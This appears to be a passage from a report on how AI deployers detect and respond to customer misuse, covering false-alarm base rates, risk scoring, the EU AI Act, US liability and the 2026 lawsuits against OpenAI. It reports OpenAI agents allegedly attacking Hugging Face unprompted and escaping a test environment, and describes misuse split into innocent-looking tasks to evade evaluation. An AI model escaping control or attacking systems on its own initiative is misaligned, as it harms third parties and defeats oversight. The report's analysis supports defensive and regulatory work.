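Anthropic's new system sends automated alerts to the customer, and no one at Anthropic reads them by default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts. This arrangement should work well for a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but it would work badly if the customer were misusing the system, since the alerts would go to those responsible.

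Outsiders notice things that a company's own staff miss. The Amazon researchers are one example, and Anthropic now has a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks. For the office agent, victims and banks matter just as much, because they see the false invoice after it arrives. A reporting address costs little, but someone has to read the messages, and a person reporting a stalker may have to disclose painful details to a company they have never dealt with.

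Finally, companies can share what they find. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and for suggesting replies for its human workers to send, so no single AI company could see the whole scheme. Anthropic passed details to the other companies, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. But if one company wrongly marks a customer as a criminal and others act on it, that person could lose several services without learning why. Companies can limit this harm by sharing technical traces before names, and by checking warnings themselves before closing accounts.

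### A hundred malicious accounts in a million

False alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests, because malicious users are rare. Suppose 100 of a deployer's million accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. The detector would then flag 90 malicious accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- Correct alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
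- False alarms: 0.5% of 999,900 = about 5,000

Only about one alarm in 57 is correct, because the base rate, the share of accounts that are malicious, is one in 10,000 in this example. Automatically banning every flagged account would remove 5,000 honest customers to stop 90 malicious ones. If one person spent ten minutes reviewing each alarm, the work would take about 21 weeks.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that GPT-4, now an old model, caught about 87 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless ones, the best overall result in their test. Some specialised products did much worse. At GPT-4's rate, a deployer would get 15,000 false alarms for every million harmless prompts. A user who sent 100 harmless prompts would have a 78 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A deployer should therefore not treat one flagged prompt as proof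 that an account is being misused.

A deployer can make a larger share of its alarms correct by looking where misuse is more common. Suppose that 10,000 of the accounts connect through known resellers, and that half of the malicious ones are among them. The same detector would then produce 45 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. But the deployer would miss the 50 malicious accounts elsewhere, and it would put 9,950 honest people under extra suspicion because of how they connect.

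A deployer can accept more false alarms when its response to them is mild. Sending a flagged question to a weaker model is a small nuisance, so a classifier that does only this can flag borderline questions too. A ban can stop a small firm's work, and a report to the police can do much more harm, so a person should review the evidence before either.

### Why Anthropic adds its risk scores

Investigators with thousands of alarms have to decide which to look at first. To do this, Anthropic uses the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from its study of banned accounts. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add the three parts of ARiES together.

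Invented scores, with each part running from 0 to 10, show why.

| User | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal who has already robbed several firms | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 343 |
| A beginner who accidentally makes a self-spreading attack program | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| A criminal with working malware but no known victim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
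| A teenager who plays a minor prank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the teenager above both the beginner and the criminal with working malware, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. But a company would want to know early about the beginner, who has made something dangerous without intending to, and the criminal, who may not have attacked anyone yet. A zero may also mean only that investigators have found nothing so far.

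But if the scores are added, a notorious criminal who used the model only to translate a few emails could get 16, the same total as the beginner, although the model hardly mattered. The criminal could score 10 for threat profile, 0 for the model's contribution and 6 for the impact of the crimes.

The previous section multiplied its estimates for the office agent to calculate expected damage, which is zero if an attack never happens. ARiES is instead meant to direct investigators' attention while much is still unknown. A deployer that copies the formula should show the three parts beside the total, so investigators can see whether a 16 comes from a beginner's accident or a criminal's reputation.

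### Restricting early or watching closely

A deployer can start with tight restrictions and loosen them as it learns, or allow most uses and watch for trouble. The argument for restricting early is strongest when a single failure could kill many people. Shah and colleagues write that developers cannot wait for such harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Bans also come too late for some users, like the Yemeni rocket engineers, who kept their offline tools. The disruption to honest users may also be temporary. Anthropic's biology block was extremely broad, but the company removed most of the unnecessary interruptions within two months. Professional biologists had to wait longer. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

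The argument for watching closely is strongest when misuse is common, each case does limited damage, and the same ability helps the victims. OpenAI argues for making security tools as widely available as it can while preventing misuse, since defenders need them too. A broad block certainly harms honest users, but attackers may switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did. A company also learns more about misuse when it permits more. OpenAI found out about spam for dubious medical products by seeing customers try to produce it, not by predicting it. But watching helps only if someone responds in time. The ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems within hours, so a weekly review of alerts would have been useless.

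The office agent's deployer can handle different misuses differently. It has good reason to block help with biological weapons from the first day, because few of its customers run a virology laboratory and the rest would hardly notice. But blocking all invoices would make the agent useless to the small firms that bought it, so the deployer would do better to let established customers send them freely, limit how many strangers a new account can email in a day, and have someone check quickly when a recipient complains.

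## What the law expects makers and deployers to foresee

If a customer uses the office agent to send a thousand false invoices, the deployer's legal responsibility in both the European Union and the United States depends largely on whether it should have expected that kind of misuse. The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, whereas American law mostly works through lawsuits afterwards.

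### The EU's definition

The AI Act's *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The same article bases "intended purpose" on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions. A company that advertises an agent for every task therefore can't use the manual to claim that it intended the agent only for spreadsheets.

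The word "may" suggests that a misuse doesn't have to be likely, but the Act sets no threshold. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says that definitions like this one create as many questions as they answer. One is whether criminal misuse counts. Product-safety rules have traditionally dealt with careless customers, but the Act's definition makes no exception for criminals, and appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets the Act as covering use by a malicious actor. That is the better reading, because crimes such as fraud and stalking are easy to foresee.

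### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the duties that mention foreseeable misuse apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used in certain sensitive areas, such as education and the courts, or as safety parts of regulated products. Under the Act, the office agent's deployer would be a "provider", and the small firms that use the agent would be "deployers".

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to identify the risks of intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, study what it learns after release, and adopt suitable measures. Read literally, the last step requires measures only against the risks identified in the first, which are those of intended use. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for measures against foreseeable misuse too. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties by themselves, so a provider might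 argue that it only has to evaluate misuse. That argument would be weak, because the evaluation would serve little purpose if nobody had to reduce the risks it found.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Other articles require the provider to warn its customers about foreseeable misuse and to make the system resistant to outsiders who try to exploit it. The customers' main duties are to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises these duties as too light, because customers often choose an agent's tools and permissions.

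A general-purpose agent may be high-risk even if its provider never meant it to be. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If an advertisement for the office agent showed a college using it to rank applicants, banning that use in the terms of service would not stop the agent from counting as high-risk.

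None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. EU governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026.

| Duties | Who has them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reducing systemic risks | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Managing risks in sensitive areas such as education | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Delayed until 2 December 2027 |
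| Managing risks in regulated products | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Delayed until 2 August 2028 |

The purpose of the EU's new Product Liability Directive is to compensate victims, who have no general right to compensation under the AI Act. Member countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. If a defect contributed to the harm, the maker owes just as much even if a third party contributed too. But the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that paid a false invoice would have to rely on other laws.

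### The most capable models and the Code of Practice

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have duties under the Act because their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread widely. They must test the models against attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model normally doesn't have these duties.

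A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to fulfil them, and a company can show that it complies by following the Code. The Code requires every such company to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three largely concern misuse. The company has to imagine realistic scenarios, test the model with the tools it might have as an agent, estimate the harm and allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know. Independent evaluators normally take part. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to restrict the model or withhold it.

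The espionage campaign that used Claude Code clearly belongs under hacking, and large-scale scams could count as manipulation. Guidance software for an ordinary rocket is not on the mandatory list, though a company would have to consider it if the risk met the general test for systemic risk. The risk that a man uses the office agent to stalk a former partner would almost certainly not meet that test. The Code is therefore most useful for catastrophes and offers little help with the false invoices and stalking that the office agent's deployer should expect most often.

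### Why tests before release may miss misuse

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Code's approach suits models better than agents, partly because criminals can divide a plan into innocent-looking tasks. In its example, someone hijacks an agent that advises people about money or health, keeps most of its advice sensible, and gradually steers users towards bad decisions. An evaluator who examined any single conversation might find nothing wrong, and outside evaluations take place only at intervals.

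The other difficulty is that nobody sees the whole system before release. The model's developer can't know which tools and permissions every later agent will have, while the company that builds the agent knows those but understands the model less well. The Act puts the heaviest misuse duties on the developer, which controls who gets the model and when. This makes sense for bioweapons, but leaves much of the monitoring to companies with fewer duties and smaller staffs.

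The Moscow buyer's ordinary-looking requests support this argument. It is a reason to keep monitoring agents after release, but it doesn't justify skipping tests, which can still show whether an agent helps with a crude fraud. The Code requires companies to collect incident reports and feedback from users, but it gives much less guidance on what to do when a series of harmless tasks adds up to a crime.

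### Foreseeable misuse in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules vary. In many states, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Foreseeable risks include those from some kinds of misuse. For example, a chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, even if a label forbids it.

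When the misuse is a crime, the maker can also argue that the crime was a "superseding cause", which would break the chain of responsibility between the maker and the victim. This defence is weaker if the design was careless because of the danger of that very crime, as when a company sells a flimsy front-door lock and a burglar breaks it.

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser they believed was in the bomb, alleging that it had sold an explosive grade of the chemical as fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. It held that the company could not have been expected to foresee the bombing, partly because so few people could build such a bomb, and that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. It also found no sign that the fertiliser was more dangerous than farmers, its ordinary buyers,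 would expect.

The decision should help a maker whose product needs a difficult add-on before it can do harm. It helps the deployer of an AI agent less, because the agent may supply the skill a user lacks. A court might also find it harder to call a misuse unforeseeable when AI companies have published detailed reports of similar cases. But a judge would first have to accept that an AI service is a product, which AI companies dispute. Some of the AirTag claims against Apple survived an early challenge, but those concerned a physical device. A specific ban, like the one Massachusetts is considering for armed robots, would avoid much of this dispute because nobody would have to prove what the maker foresaw.

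### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. This was not misuse, because no user had asked for the attack, but the case also raises the question of what a company should foresee. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

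Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the state's reasons. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately removed protections during testing, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-driven cyber attacks for almost ten years.

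The signs of escape are much stronger evidence than the general warnings because they concerned the same agents in the same test environment. A company can warn about AI hacking for a decade and still be unable to predict a particular attack. The early warnings about terrorists' drones had the same limitation.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The difference doesn't prove concealment, because the others may have been trivial. Outsiders can't tell whether they were because, according to the state, OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all of them.

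*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also says it has since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The first point may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, since a problem every company has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The second mostly concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, so it does little to answer the claim that the company was careless beforehand.

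The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits and penalize each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each misled user instead. The ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money, because they could affect how it tests its models.

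### The other suits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It alleges that he and the company ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

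In September, a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and that some also want limits on self-improving AI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the states allege ChatGPT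 helped users plan violent attacks, which would be misuse in the ordinary sense. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards.

Private suits test the superseding-cause argument more directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has also invoked free speech, but a victim's widow says this cannot shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

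The argument about factual information is plausible for a chatbot that repeats information found in any library, but it would be much less convincing for an agent that breaks into a network or sends a false invoice itself.

| Who sued | Main complaint | Stage at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | ChatGPT is dangerous and OpenAI knew it | In state court; no public ruling on the request for limits |
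| Eight states | OpenAI misled consumers about safety | Complaints filed in eight state courts |
| California | OpenAI tested dangerous agents without adequate safeguards | Complaint filed |
| Victims of the Florida State shooting | ChatGPT helped the gunman | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |

### Whether writing risks down increases liability

These suits will worry any company about to list possible misuses of its product, because California is using OpenAI's own warnings against it and Florida is using warnings from the company's experts. In another case, a woman says she reported a ChatGPT user who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI acknowledged her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. That reply would make it easier for her to prove what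 the company knew. Police later arrested the user over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the office agent's deployer not to write a list. Whether having no list would help in court depends on how well known the misuse was.

| What the deployer did | A well-known misuse, such as false invoices | An obscure misuse that only a careful search would find |
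|---|---|---|
| Listed it and took reasonable precautions | Good evidence of care | Good evidence of care |
| Listed it and did nothing, without a good reason | Strong evidence of fault | Strong evidence of fault |
| Never looked | Poor defence, since it should have known | May escape liability |

Choosing not to investigate possible misuses helps a company only when the misuse is obscure. Courts ask what a maker should have known as well as what it did know, so a company that never considered invoice fraud would gain little, because the victims could show the court newspaper reports of earlier frauds. If a company lists possible misuses and then takes sensible precautions, the list is useful evidence in its favor. Even a decision to do nothing may look reasonable if the record explains it. The company is in the most trouble if it identified a serious danger and an affordable remedy but ignored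 both.

Still, the last cell of the table is a problem, because a careful search is most valuable for misuses that nobody else has noticed. The law can make companies less tempted to avoid looking. When the EU's high-risk duties take effect, providers will have to document their risk management, so keeping no record will itself break the rules. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, which removes one reason to delay a repair, but that rule doesn't usually protect a list of possible misuses written before the harm.

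Companies can also have lawyers commission the risk review, which may keep parts of it confidential in an American court. This protects frank discussion but keeps outsiders from checking those parts. A reasonable compromise is to keep legal advice confidential and record the tests, decisions and precautions separately.

Publishing the list of possible misuses warns customers and potential victims and lets outsiders point out what is missing. It could also give criminals ideas, so the list should describe kinds of misuse without explaining how to carry them out. A company should promise only safeguards that it uses. Much of California's case is about an alleged difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. Such a difference would be a problem even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

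None of the government suits has produced a ruling on whether such warnings prove care or fault. A deployer that intends to act on what it finds already has a fairly strong reason to keep records, but keeping them creates a legal risk for a deployer that doesn't intend to act, and probably should.

### Records an outsider could check

A judge, regulator or insurer can't tell from a well-written policy whether anyone followed it. The most useful records are those staff made while doing the work.

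| Record | What it lets an outsider check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list of misuses, with authors and reasons for omissions | Whether the deployer considered a misuse before release | Every entry dates from after the first complaint |
| Safer designs that the deployer considered, with their costs | Whether it rejected a practical alternative | Only the chosen design appears |
| Test plans and full results | Whether testers had enough time, tools and freedom | There are no failures |
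| Abuse reports and the response to each | Whether anyone acted, and how quickly | Staff acknowledged reports and then closed them |
| Complete log of incidents | Whether public statements match what the company knew | The public total is much lower, without explanation |
| Changes to the model, tools and safeguards | Whether the deployer repeated its review | A new tool arrived but the list stayed the same |

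An outside auditor should follow a few cases from beginning to end. For the office agent, the auditor might pick ten complaints about false invoices at random, find the accounts responsible, and check when staff read each complaint, what they did, and whether the person behind the account soon came back. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they would quickly show if nobody was reading complaints sent to the reporting address.

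The deployer should also keep what its model supplier told it about the safeguards. If the supplier's classifiers don't cover invoice fraud, the record should show that the deployer knew this and added its own check. The deployer can deposit a dated copy of the list with an auditor at release to prove that it didn't write the list after a lawsuit. It doesn't need to keep every customer's conversations, because summaries and the evidence from investigated cases are usually enough and expose fewer innocent people if stolen.

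A small company can document all this in a few pages, while a developer of frontier models needs far more. In either case, the most convincing entries record decisions that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a launch, removing a tool or refusing a profitable customer. If the deployer found every risk acceptable and never changed its plans, an outsider has good reason to doubt that the review could have changed them.
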